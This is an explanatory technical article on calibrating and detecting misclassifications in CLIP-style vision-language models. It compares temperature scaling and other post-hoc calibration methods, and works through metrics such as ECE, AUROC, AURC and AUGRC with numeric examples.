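# Detecting misclassifications in vision-language models after training, compared with temperature scaling and other confidence calibration methods

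## What do calibration and misclassification detection each measure?

A vision-language model (VLM) relates images to text. Contrastive VLMs score how well an image matches a piece of text, so they can classify images given only the names of the classes. Such a classifier returns a label and a confidence between 0 and 1. The classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the labels with confidence 0.8 are correct. Misclassification detection, also called failure prediction, uses confidence to find wrong labels. This requires confidence to be lower for wrong labels than for right ones, so that a person can review only the doubtful cases. Post-hoc methods for either purpose work with what the trained model computes and don't change its weights.

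Calibration and misclassification detection are different goals, though they are easy to confuse. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) criticizes research on uncertainty for often treating them as the same, promising "meaningful confidence values" without settling what the values will be used for. An example below shows the difference using ten predictions.

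### How CLIP arrives at a label and a confidence

The best-known contrastive model is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained two networks together on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. The image encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a text into an embedding of the same length. In each batch of 32,768 pairs, training adjusted both encoders to bring each image's embedding close to that of its own text and far from those of the other texts in the batch. Closeness is measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

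Nothing so far involves a list of classes. The list comes in afterwards, from the user. To sort photographs of pets by breed, the user writes one prompt per breed, typically "a photo of a [CLASS]", and the text encoder embeds each prompt. CLIP then embeds the photograph, takes its cosine similarity with every prompt, multiplies each similarity by a constant, and passes the results (the logits) through a softmax, a function that exponentiates them and divides by their sum so that they become positive numbers adding up to one. In the notation of Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), from *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction*, the probability of class $c$ for image $x$ is

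$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(f_x, t_c)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(\cos(f_x, t_j)/\tau\right)},$$

where $f_x$ is the image embedding, $t_c$ is the text embedding for class $c$, and dividing by $\tau$ is the same as multiplying by $1/\tau$. The label is the class with the largest probability. This is zero-shot classification: CLIP has had no training examples for the task. It works well enough that, on the ImageNet benchmark, CLIP equalled the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a network that had learned from 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

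The multiplier $1/\tau$ deserves a closer look, because CLIP's confidence depends heavily on it. Radford and colleagues let training set it along with the weights. It started at 1/0.07, about 14, and they capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. In the finished models it sits at about that ceiling. Suppose a photograph has similarity 0.27 with the prompt for "dog", 0.25 with "wolf" and 0.15 with "seaplane". A softmax over the bare similarities gives "dog" a probability of 0.35, scarcely better than a one-in-three guess. After multiplication by 100 the logits are 27, 25 and 15, and "dog" gets 0.88. The label is "dog" in both cases. So whether CLIP looks hesitant or sure owes a good deal to a constant that suited the job of matching captions to pictures, and at no point did anyone compare the resulting 0.88 with how often such labels are right. (Temperature scaling, the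 most common calibration method, adjusts this same constant after training.)

By default, the confidence in a prediction is the probability of the predicted class, 0.88 in the example. This is usually called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also give a stricter definition in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, which requires the whole vector of class probabilities to match the true class frequencies. This is hard to check because the same vector rarely appears twice in a finite test set, so researchers mostly use the definition above.

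Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, because a single prediction is either right or wrong and can't match a confidence strictly between 0 and 1. Researchers therefore sort test predictions into bins of similar confidence and plot each bin's accuracy against its average confidence in a reliability diagram. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence (for example, an average confidence of 0.9 when only 70% of the predictions are right), and points above it indicate underconfidence.

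Suppose two models label the same ten images, and each gets seven right. Model A gives all ten labels a confidence of 0.7. Model B gives its seven right labels 0.6 and its three wrong ones 0.5. Model A's reliability diagram has a single point on the diagonal, at 0.7 on both axes, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these images. Model B's diagram has two points, both far from the diagonal, since none of its labels at confidence 0.5 is right and all of those at 0.6 are. Model B is therefore badly miscalibrated, but it is better for finding the three errors, because its wrong labels all have lower confidence than its right ones.

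### Misclassification detection

A misclassification detector consists of a score $\kappa(x)$ and a threshold $\delta$. It accepts the label if $\kappa(x) \geq \delta$ and flags it otherwise. The score can be the model's own confidence, a distance or a raw similarity. It doesn't have to be a probability, because a threshold uses only the order in which the score ranks the predictions. A threshold of 0.55 accepts every right label from Model B and flags every wrong one, while any threshold for Model A either accepts all ten labels or flags all ten.

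Detecting images of unknown classes, usually called out-of-distribution detection, is a different task from detecting misclassifications because none of the available class names is correct for those images. A misclassification is a wrong choice among names that include the right one. Dong and colleagues note that methods for one task often do badly at the other.

The standard baseline comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which proposed using the maximum softmax probability as the detection score and tested it on image and text classifiers and a speech recogniser. One of its results shows the difference between calibration and misclassification detection. A classifier for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories, gave its wrong labels an average confidence of 80%, which is a very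 poor estimate of how often those labels were right. Yet a randomly chosen right label had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time.

The softmax baseline has been hard to beat. Jaeger and colleagues tested it on ordinary image classifiers against methods from four research communities that had seldom compared their methods with one another. They used six image datasets and many altered versions of them, which included corrupted pictures, unfamiliar subtypes of a known class, and new classes. None of the published methods beat the softmax baselines across the realistic range of failures. Some specialised scores did beat them, but only on new classes. For CLIP, Dong and colleagues also found that plain MSP often detected misclassifications better than scores borrowed from out-of-distribution detection.

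### Metrics that depend on the value of the confidence

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which boils the reliability diagram down to one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins of equal width,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that is right and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is their average confidence. Model A's ECE is 0. For Model B, with one bin per value, the seven labels at 0.6 contribute 0.7 × |1 − 0.6| = 0.28 and the three at 0.5 contribute 0.3 × |0 − 0.5| = 0.15, which makes 0.43.

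The Brier score is a mean squared error. Its binary form compares each confidence with 1 if the label was right and with 0 if it was wrong. Model A scores (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21 and Model B scores (7 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.5²)/10 = 0.187. Lower is better, so Model B has the better score even though it is the miscalibrated one. A multiclass form adds up the squared errors over all the classes. The two forms are not interchangeable, since with only two classes the multiclass score is exactly double the binary score. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), an evaluation of reliability scores on CIFAR-10, reports the multiclass form for the classifier and the binary form for detectors that output a probability of error. That choice is sensible, but a table column labelled only "Brier score" could refer to either form.

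The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome. For a classifier, that is normally the probability of the correct class. NLL can also be applied, like the binary Brier score, only to whether the label is right, which gives about 0.61 for Model A and 0.57 for Model B. A wrong label at 0.99 confidence adds 4.6 to the sum before averaging, and the penalty grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1, whereas the binary Brier penalty for one prediction is at most 1.

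Model B does better on both scores because both combine calibration with the ability to tell right labels from wrong ones (the Brier score splits algebraically into terms for each). A fall in either score is therefore weak evidence that calibration in particular has improved. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the same mixing for the opposite reason, that calibration affects the score when someone wants to measure only ranking.

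### Metrics that depend on the order

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The ten predictions contain 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. Model B ranks all 21 correctly, so its AUROC is 1. Model A ties on every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect AUROC. If Model B's scores of 0.6 became 0.9 and its scores of 0.5 became 0.1, its ECE would fall from 0.43 to 0.10, but its AUROC would still be 1.

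FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold. It is the share of wrong predictions accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct ones. (FPR90 is the same measure at 90%.) FPR95 can be high even when AUROC looks respectable. In tests by Dong and colleagues on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, CLIP's maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 87% but an FPR95 of 68%, so a user who kept 95% of the correct labels would also have accepted about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

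The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) comes in two versions. With right predictions as the positive class, precision is the share of accepted predictions that are right, and recall is the share of right predictions that the threshold accepts. With errors as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, and recall is the share of errors that the detector flags. A useless score gets an AUPR roughly equal to the positive class's share of predictions, called the base rate. Model A therefore has an AUPR of 0.7 for successes and 0.3 for errors, while Model B has 1 for both. AUPR is hard to interpret without the base rate, which Hendrycks and Gimpel print beside every AUPR. They got an error AUPR of 43% on CIFAR-10 and 62% on the harder CIFAR-100. The figure rose because errors made up 21% of predictions on CIFAR-100, compared with 5% on CIFAR-10. The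 detector did not get better, and its AUROC fell from 93% to 87%.

The remaining metrics belong to selective classification, where a system answers only if its score clears the threshold and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Sort the $N$ predictions from the highest score to the lowest, and let $R_k$ be the error rate among the first $k$. The risk-coverage curve plots $R_k$ against $k/N$, and the area under it, AURC, is the average

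$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k,$$

in the discrete form that Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) use in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*. Lower is better. For Model B, the error rate is 0 for the first seven steps and then 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, which averages to about 0.065. Model A cannot order its predictions, and a random order has an expected error rate of 30% at every coverage. Its AURC is therefore 0.30. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of selective prediction in chemistry, points out, that holds generally: the AURC of a random order is the model's overall error rate.

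Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, since at full coverage the errors have to come in. Excess AURC subtracts this unavoidable part. Model B's ranking is perfect, so its excess is 0, and Model A's is about 0.235. Traub and colleagues credit both AURC and its excess version to work by Yonatan Geifman and colleagues in 2018, and offer a replacement for both, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). The change is in the denominator. Selective risk divides the accepted errors by the number of accepted predictions; generalized risk divides them by the number of all predictions, accepted or not. It is thus the probability that an arbitrary input produces an error which slips past the threshold. For large samples there is a closed form,

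$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2,$$

with acc for accuracy. It gives 0.15 for Model A and 0.045 for Model B. (Averaging over only ten steps, as for AURC above, gives 0.165 and 0.06.)

| Metric | Better is | Model A | Model B | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | lower | 0 | 0.43 | confidence values and accuracy |
| Brier score (binary) | lower | 0.21 | 0.187 | confidence values and accuracy |
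| NLL (binary) | lower | 0.61 | 0.57 | confidence values and accuracy |
| AUROC | higher | 0.5 | 1 | order only |
| FPR95 | lower | 1 | 0 | order only |
| AUPR, successes | higher | 0.7 | 1 | order and accuracy |
| AUPR, errors | higher | 0.3 | 1 | order and accuracy |
| AURC | lower | 0.30 | 0.065 | order and accuracy |
| Excess AURC | lower | 0.235 | 0 | order and, less strongly, accuracy |
| AUGRC | lower | 0.15 | 0.045 | order and accuracy |

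ECE is the only row in which Model A wins.

CLIP's results on two datasets in the tests by Dong and colleagues show how much accuracy affects AURC. MSP ranks predictions about equally well on Caltech101 and on UCF101, a set of human actions, with AUROCs of 87.0% and 86.0%. Its AURC, multiplied by 1,000 as is customary, is 12.2 on Caltech101 and 122.4 on UCF101. Almost all of that tenfold gap comes from CLIP's accuracy, which is 93% on Caltech101 and 65% on UCF101. Excess AURC was supposed to remove this effect but does so only in part. A perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 2.3 on Caltech101 and 69.1 on UCF101, which leaves excesses of roughly 10 and 53. These still differ by a factor of five, although the AUROCs are nearly identical. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) therefore interprets excess AURC only alongside a measure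 of the classifier's own performance.

### Conventions that change the numbers

Researchers do not agree on which predictions count as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel report results both ways, while Gogulapati treats errors as positive and gives higher scores to predictions that are more likely wrong. The choice does not affect AUROC, because swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the score leaves the probability unchanged. It makes a large difference to AUPR, as Model A's 0.7 and 0.3 show, and it can entirely change the conclusion drawn from FPR95. For example, suppose the same seven right and three wrong labels are ranked with one error at the top and the other two at the bottom. If right labels are the positive class, a threshold that accepts all seven also accepts one of the three errors, so FPR95 is 33%. If errors are the positive class, the threshold has to flag all three, including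 the one at the top, which means also flagging all seven right labels, so FPR95 is 100%.

Test sets also vary in what they contain. AURC is normally computed on images from known classes, but *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends it to test sets that also contain images from unknown classes, where accepting any unknown image raises the risk. In the out-of-distribution experiments in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), the positive class for AUPR is "image from a known class", whether or not the model classifies it correctly. These AURC and AUPR figures are not comparable with those in the table above, although the metrics have the same names.

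Tied confidence scores are a smaller problem, but they can still distort results. Model A's AURC is 0.30 only if the calculation averages over all possible orders of its tied predictions, as Gogulapati does. A program that keeps the order of the input file could return anything from 0.065, if the correct predictions come first, to 0.63, if the errors do. Jaeger and colleagues found that ties arise in practice when one logit is far above the others, because ordinary 32-bit precision rounds the top probability to exactly 1. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this rounding alone lowered the AUROC of MSP from 94.9% to 85.9%. Jaeger and colleagues recommend using 64-bit precision or rescaling the logits by a temperature before the softmax. If a paper reports beating "the MSP baseline" on a highly accurate model without either precaution, some of its margin may come from rounding.

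### Criticisms of the metrics

Binned ECE is a biased estimate of calibration error, and the bias can go either way. Random variation in the sample pushes it up. A model that is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.7 will get exactly seven out of ten such images right in only about 27% of samples. In the other samples ECE is above zero, and because it uses absolute values, gaps in opposite directions don't cancel when averaged across samples. The average ECE of this perfectly calibrated model is 0.11 with ten images in the bin and about 0.012 with a thousand. Small test sets and narrow bins therefore make a model look worse calibrated than it is.

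Wide bins have the opposite effect, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out within a bin. If 0.5 and 0.6 fall into the same bin, Model B's ten predictions have an average confidence of 0.57 and an accuracy of 0.7, and its ECE drops from 0.43 to 0.13. Merging bins can never raise ECE. An ECE therefore means little without the number of bins and the size of the test set, and a small difference between two methods may be just sampling noise.

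Jaeger and colleagues object to comparing classifiers by AUROC because a method that changes the classifier also changes which predictions are errors, so a classifier that gets worse by adding easily spotted errors can gain AUROC. Improving a classifier can also lower its AUROC. The ranking with one error at the top and two at the bottom has an accuracy of 70% and an AUROC of 0.67. Suppose a better classifier gets the two bottom images right and all the scores stay the same. Accuracy rises to 90%, but AUROC falls to 0 because the only remaining error ranks above every correct prediction.

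For this reason Jaeger and colleagues argue for AURC as the primary metric, since it reflects both how few errors a classifier makes and how well a confidence score detects them. For example, they reproduced an earlier result in which ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to predict the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many runs of a network with random units switched off. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better (lower) AURC on both datasets, narrowly on CIFAR-10 (5.23 against 5.32) and clearly on CIFAR-100 (67.0 against 72.7).

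Traub and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the earlier one, agree that a metric should cover both accuracy and ranking, but they reject AURC because of how it weights individual errors. An error at the top of the ranking is in every accepted set, including the very small ones, where it makes up a large share of the predictions. Among 1,000 predictions, an error in first place adds nearly eleven times as much to AURC as an error in 500th place. It adds only twice as much to AUGRC, which weights each error in proportion to the number of accepted sets that contain it.

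In the ten-prediction example, the order with one error on top has an AURC of 0.32, which is worse than Model A's 0.30, although Model A cannot rank at all. Moving the three errors to fifth, seventh and eighth place lowers AURC to 0.17 but does not change AUROC (0.67), accuracy (70%) or AUGRC. On real data, Traub and colleagues compared 13 scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of them. On CIFAR-10, they found that AURC favoured one method over another that had both a more accurate classifier and a better ranking. A handful of errors out of 446 caused this. The images behind the most confident errors were mostly ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC was partly measuring the quality of the labels.

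Luo and colleagues defend the heavy weight on the most confident predictions as sensible, because those predictions stay in the accepted set as the threshold rises. The malware study considered AUGRC but kept excess AURC because it focused on low coverage. The two metrics ranked its methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The heavier weight seems right for a system that accepts only the most confident tenth of its predictions, since an error among them does more harm and should count for more. AUGRC is the better summary for a system that accepts most predictions, and it is also safer on datasets with doubtful labels.

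If a post-hoc method leaves a frozen model's labels unchanged, accuracy is fixed. By the closed form above, AUGRC then improves exactly when AUROC does, so the two must put competing methods in the same order. AURC can still order them differently. When accuracy changes, a single combined metric can hide changes in how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found this in *The Cost of Reasoning*, a study of VLMs that write their answers. On two benchmarks, asking the models to reason step by step made them more accurate and improved the AUGRC of confidence scores based on the probability of the answer's words, but a separate measure of ranking alone got worse.

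## How do temperature scaling and the other calibration methods work?

Temperature scaling corrects a classifier's confidence by dividing its logits by a single well-chosen constant. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made it the standard calibration method for neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. The image and text classifiers they tested typically had an ECE between 4% and 10%, and temperature scaling brought it below 2.5% in nearly every case. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) trace the idea to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox, who used it to test whether probabilities were calibrated.

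### Fitting the temperature

The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside labelled images that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Run the finished model on them once and store the logits. The weights stay as they are.
3. Find the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on the calibration set.
4. From then on, divide all logits by this $T$ before the softmax.

With $z_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $y_i$ for the correct class of calibration image $x_i$, the new probabilities and the chosen temperature are

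$$\hat p_k(x;T) = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}, \qquad T^* = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \hat p_{y_i}(x_i;T).$$

Take the photograph from the previous section, which had logits of 27 for "dog", 25 for "wolf" and 15 for "seaplane".

| $T$ | dog | wolf | seaplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.000 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.730 | 0.268 | 0.002 |
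| 10 | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.142 |

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. The label is "dog" in every row, because dividing every logit by the same positive number can't change which one is largest. Temperature scaling therefore never changes a classifier's accuracy, although it can change how different images rank by confidence.

Suppose the calibration set has 100 photographs with exactly these logits, and the top class is right for 73 of them and the runner-up for the other 27. The model is overconfident, with a confidence of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.73. Its average NLL is 0.67 at $T = 1$, 0.64 at $T = 4$, and lowest at about $T = 1.9$, where it is 0.58. Fitting therefore sets $T$ to about 1.9, which lowers the confidence to 0.74. In a real calibration set the logits differ from image to image, so a single $T$ may soften some predictions too much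 and others too little.

The best temperature is easy to find. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the NLL is a convex function of $1/T$, so any local minimum is also the global minimum, and Guo and colleagues found the best temperature in a fraction of a second. Some services return only probabilities, not logits, but raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the sum of the results has the same effect.

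The fit goes wrong if the calibration set contains no errors. If all 100 labels in the example were right, the NLL would keep falling as $T$ approached 0, and the "calibrated" confidence would be 100% for everything. This can easily happen with an accurate classifier and a small calibration set. If a classifier is right 99% of the time, a random set of 50 images has about a 60% chance of containing no errors. Mattei and Loureiro suggest either forbidding temperatures below 1 or adding a slight penalty that keeps the fit away from extremes. The penalty seems better for CLIP, which sometimes needs a temperature below 1.

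One can also choose $T$ so that average confidence equals accuracy on the calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro describe this as competitive with the usual fit, which minimizes NLL.

### Platt, vector and matrix scaling

Temperature scaling is a simplified form of Platt scaling, a method for classifiers with two classes and one logit $z$. Platt scaling replaces the probability $\sigma(z)$ with $\sigma(az + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and fits $a$ and $b$ on labelled data. The multiplier $a$ works like $1/T$. The shift $b$ corrects a general bias towards one class and can change the predicted label when $z$ is close to zero.

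Guo and colleagues extended Platt scaling to many classes in two ways. Vector scaling gives each class its own multiplier and shift. If the shift for "wolf" were 3 in the example and everything else stayed the same, "wolf" would have a logit of 28 and become the label. Matrix scaling lets every new logit depend on all the old ones by computing $Wz + b$ with a full matrix $W$. For $K$ classes, vector scaling fits $2K$ numbers and matrix scaling fits $K^2 + K$.

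The extra freedom did not help. The table gives Guo and colleagues' results for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100. They fitted every method on the same 5,000 images, about 50 for each of the 100 classes.

| Method | Numbers to fit | ECE | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.53% | 27.83% |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1.26% | 27.83% |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 1.32% | 27.82% |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 25.49% | 38.77% |
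| Histogram binning | one per bin and class | 2.66% | 34.78% |
| Isotonic regression | depends on the data | 4.99% | 28.41% |

Matrix scaling overfitted badly, and it did not converge on ImageNet, where it would have had about a million parameters to fit. Vector scaling worked, but it learned nearly the same multiplier for every class, which made it nearly equivalent to temperature scaling. Guo and colleagues concluded that the miscalibration of these networks is a simple problem and can be corrected simply. Later researchers got better results from matrix scaling by regularising it carefully, and Mattei and Loureiro consider the regularised version competitive.

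Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only method of the form $Wz + b$ that never changes a predicted label. A more flexible method must therefore either risk changing predicted labels or transform the logits nonlinearly.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning adjusts the probabilities rather than the logits. It sorts the calibration predictions into bins by probability and replaces each probability with the accuracy of its bin. If 70% of the predictions between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct, every later prediction in that range gets a probability of 0.7.

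With many classes, the usual procedure does this separately for each class ("dog or not dog", "wolf or not wolf") and then picks the class with the highest corrected probability. This often changes the predicted label, because each class has too few positive examples for its bins to be reliable. For one ImageNet network, histogram binning lowered the ECE from 6.3% to 4.5% but raised the error rate from 23% to 48%. Binning only the confidence of the predicted label avoids this problem, because the corrected confidence is not compared with those of other classes.

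Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it chooses the edges of the steps from the data and never gives a higher input a lower output. Applying it class by class can still change the predicted labels, though in tests by Guo and colleagues this raised the error rate by less than one percentage point in most cases. Isotonic regression is more flexible than histogram binning but had a higher ECE on most datasets. Both methods need enough labelled images to fill every bin or step, and Guo and colleagues used 5,000 for CIFAR and 25,000 for ImageNet. Temperature scaling beat both methods on nearly all of the image datasets.

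### A separate temperature for each image

If photographs need $T = 1$ and drawings need $T = 3$, no single temperature suits both. A small neural network can be trained to output a temperature for each image, as in *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021). This method still divides each image's logits by one positive number, so the predicted labels stay the same. But the network has many weights to fit, so it should need more labelled images than a single $T$ does.

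A more modest extension takes a weighted average of three versions of the prediction, using fitted weights. One version uses an adjustable temperature, one uses $T = 1$, and one uses an infinite temperature, which gives every class the same probability. Averaging can't change the predicted label either, because no version ranks another class above the originally predicted class.

### Feature clipping

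*Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration* (2024) adjusts a classifier's features, the numbers from which its last layer computes the logits. Feature clipping lowers every feature above a threshold to that threshold. The aim is to make overconfident predictions less certain while preserving the information in predictions that are already well calibrated.

Clipping can change the predicted label. Suppose an image has the features (4, 1), class A has the weights (1, 0), and class B has the weights (0.5, 1.2). The logits are 4 for A and 3.2 for B, so the label is A with a confidence of 0.69. Clipping at 2 changes the features to (2, 1) and the logits to 2 and 2.2, so the label becomes B with a confidence of 0.55. A higher threshold makes these changes rarer but also corrects the confidence less. The method should need only a few labelled images because the threshold is the only number to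 choose.

### Changing the training instead

Other methods try to prevent overconfidence during training. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the training loss, which a network can keep lowering by becoming more confident even after it gets almost all its training images right. In one of their CIFAR-100 runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training, but the NLL on test images rose, meaning that the predicted probabilities got worse. They also found that stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved calibration well beyond the point where it stopped improving accuracy.

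The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) classifies calibration methods of this kind as regularization. Well-known examples are label smoothing, mixup and focal loss.

Label smoothing changes the training targets. A dog photograph normally has a target of 1 for "dog" and 0 for the other classes. With three classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target becomes 0.933 for "dog" and 0.033 for each of the others, so the loss rises if the network's confidence in "dog" goes above 93.3%.

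Mixup changes the images as well. It blends two training pictures, say 70% dog and 30% wolf, and trains the network to give those classes probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which teaches it to express uncertainty.

Focal loss multiplies the usual loss, $-\ln p$, by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. With $\gamma = 2$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.17 at $p = 0.5$, and from 0.105 to 0.001 at $p = 0.9$. Raising $p$ above 0.9 therefore reduces the loss by almost nothing.

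All three methods produce different weights, so they can change any predicted label. They need the whole labelled training set but no calibration set. They therefore can't be used for zero-shot classification, which has no such training set, and apply to CLIP only when someone fine-tunes it.

### One temperature for each CLIP model

Ordinary temperature scaling doesn't fit the way people use CLIP either. It needs labelled images from the task, and people choose zero-shot classification because they have none. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) proposed fitting $T$ once per model, on ImageNet, and reusing it for every later task.

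They tested this on nine openly available CLIP models that differed in architecture and training data. They fitted each temperature with the prompt "a photo of {}" and then measured ECE on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the scene dataset SUN397, with up to 18 prompts per dataset. For comparison, they fitted temperatures in the usual way, with labelled images from each test dataset.

| Model and training data | ECE, no scaling | ECE, $T$ from ImageNet | ECE, $T$ from the test dataset |
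|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 4.69% | 3.06% | 1.66% |
| ViT-B/32, LAION-2B | 3.88% | 2.69% | 0.80% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 6.34% | 2.22% | 0.91% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 4.65% | 2.96% | 0.98% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 6.68% | 1.36% | 0.72% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 3.17% | 2.38% | 0.85% |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 3.67% | 2.47% | 0.88% |
| ResNet-50, YFCC15M | 26.69% | 7.60% | 2.61% |
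| ResNet-50, CC12M | 26.56% | 6.18% | 3.31% |

The borrowed temperature helped every model. Averaged over the seven vision transformers (the ViT rows), it cut the ECE from 4.7% to 2.4%. A temperature fitted on the test dataset cut it to 1.0%, so labelled images from the actual task are still useful. The ResNet-50 models, which had much smaller training sets, had a far higher ECE than the vision transformers before scaling and still had a higher one afterwards.

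For the two models whose results LeVine and colleagues plotted in detail, the best temperatures were around 1.55 and 1.35, and they barely changed between datasets and prompts. A temperature of 1.5 would lower the "dog" confidence from 0.88 to 0.79. Surprisingly, a model's best temperature is about the same for CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, as for SUN397, which has 397. A plausible reason is that CLIP multiplies its similarities by the same number in every task, so a number that is too large for one task is too large for the others.

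### How far a fitted temperature carries over

Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested the same idea much more widely in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*. Their 35 models included many versions of CLIP, as well as SigLIP, BLIP and Flava, which have different training objectives. They compared these with ordinary classifiers trained on ImageNet. The test images included sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions.

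Before scaling, the VLMs were not reliably better calibrated than the ordinary classifiers. With temperatures fitted on ImageNet photographs, the VLMs' average ECE fell to 5%, while the ordinary classifiers' rose to 15%. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) describes the same contrast on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. It also links higher accuracy to better calibration after scaling, but it measures calibration with NLL, which depends directly on accuracy, so the link is partly a result of the choice of metric.

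Tu and colleagues then varied the calibration set in several ways:

- **Different classes.** Temperatures fitted on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 lowered the ECE on sketches and renditions of ImageNet classes.
- **Coarser or finer classes.** Fitting on broad names such as "bag" helped with narrow ones such as "backpack", and the reverse also worked. The results were only slightly worse than with matching names.
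- **Different prompts.** A temperature fitted with one randomly chosen prompt also worked for other prompts, including prompts written by a language model.
- **Fewer images.** The ECE stopped improving after 40 to 50 images, even on ImageNet, where most of the 1,000 classes then have no image in the calibration set.

The last result is the most useful in practice, but it is an average over ten random draws, so it doesn't show how poor the worst draws were. It also comes largely from hard tasks, where 50 images will nearly always include some errors. An easy task may need a larger calibration set to include some.

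Among the other calibration methods, histogram binning and a method that fits a smooth curve from confidence to accuracy each needed about 100 images, although histogram binning didn't help every model. Vector scaling needed about 5,000 because it requires examples of every class. Vector scaling and histogram binning can't be applied to new classes because their corrections are specific to particular classes.

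Tu and colleagues calibrated without real images. They had GPT-3 write descriptions of each class and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turn them into pictures, so each picture's label was already known. One picture per class was enough to reduce the average ECE on sketches from 17% to 7% over four sets of classes, though it was still 12% for one set of living things. This is a convenient option for someone with no labelled images, but ImageNet-style classes are probably easy for an image generator, and medical scans or factory defects might not be.

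### Where a single temperature works less well

*How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) studies CLIP models trained across many separate devices, with the unmodified zero-shot model as a reference. The reference model's ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 improved at a temperature of about 0.5 and got rapidly worse as the temperature rose. Unlike the models of LeVine and colleagues, it was underconfident, so their temperature of 1.5 would have made its calibration worse. A temperature that works across tasks for one model may not work for another model.

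Temperature scaling may work less well for SigLIP than for CLIP. CLIP is trained with a softmax in which texts compete for each image, as classes do in classification. SigLIP is trained to classify each image-text pair separately as matching or not, so its training doesn't prepare the scores for a softmax over classes. *Language as a Label* (2025), which classifies photographs of everyday postures, finds that a single temperature brings confidence closer to accuracy for two CLIP-type models, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP 2, but works less well for SigLIP. The difference in training is a reasonable explanation, but the study is small, and Tu and colleagues found temperature scaling effective overall for a set of models that included SigLIP. A larger test on SigLIP is needed.

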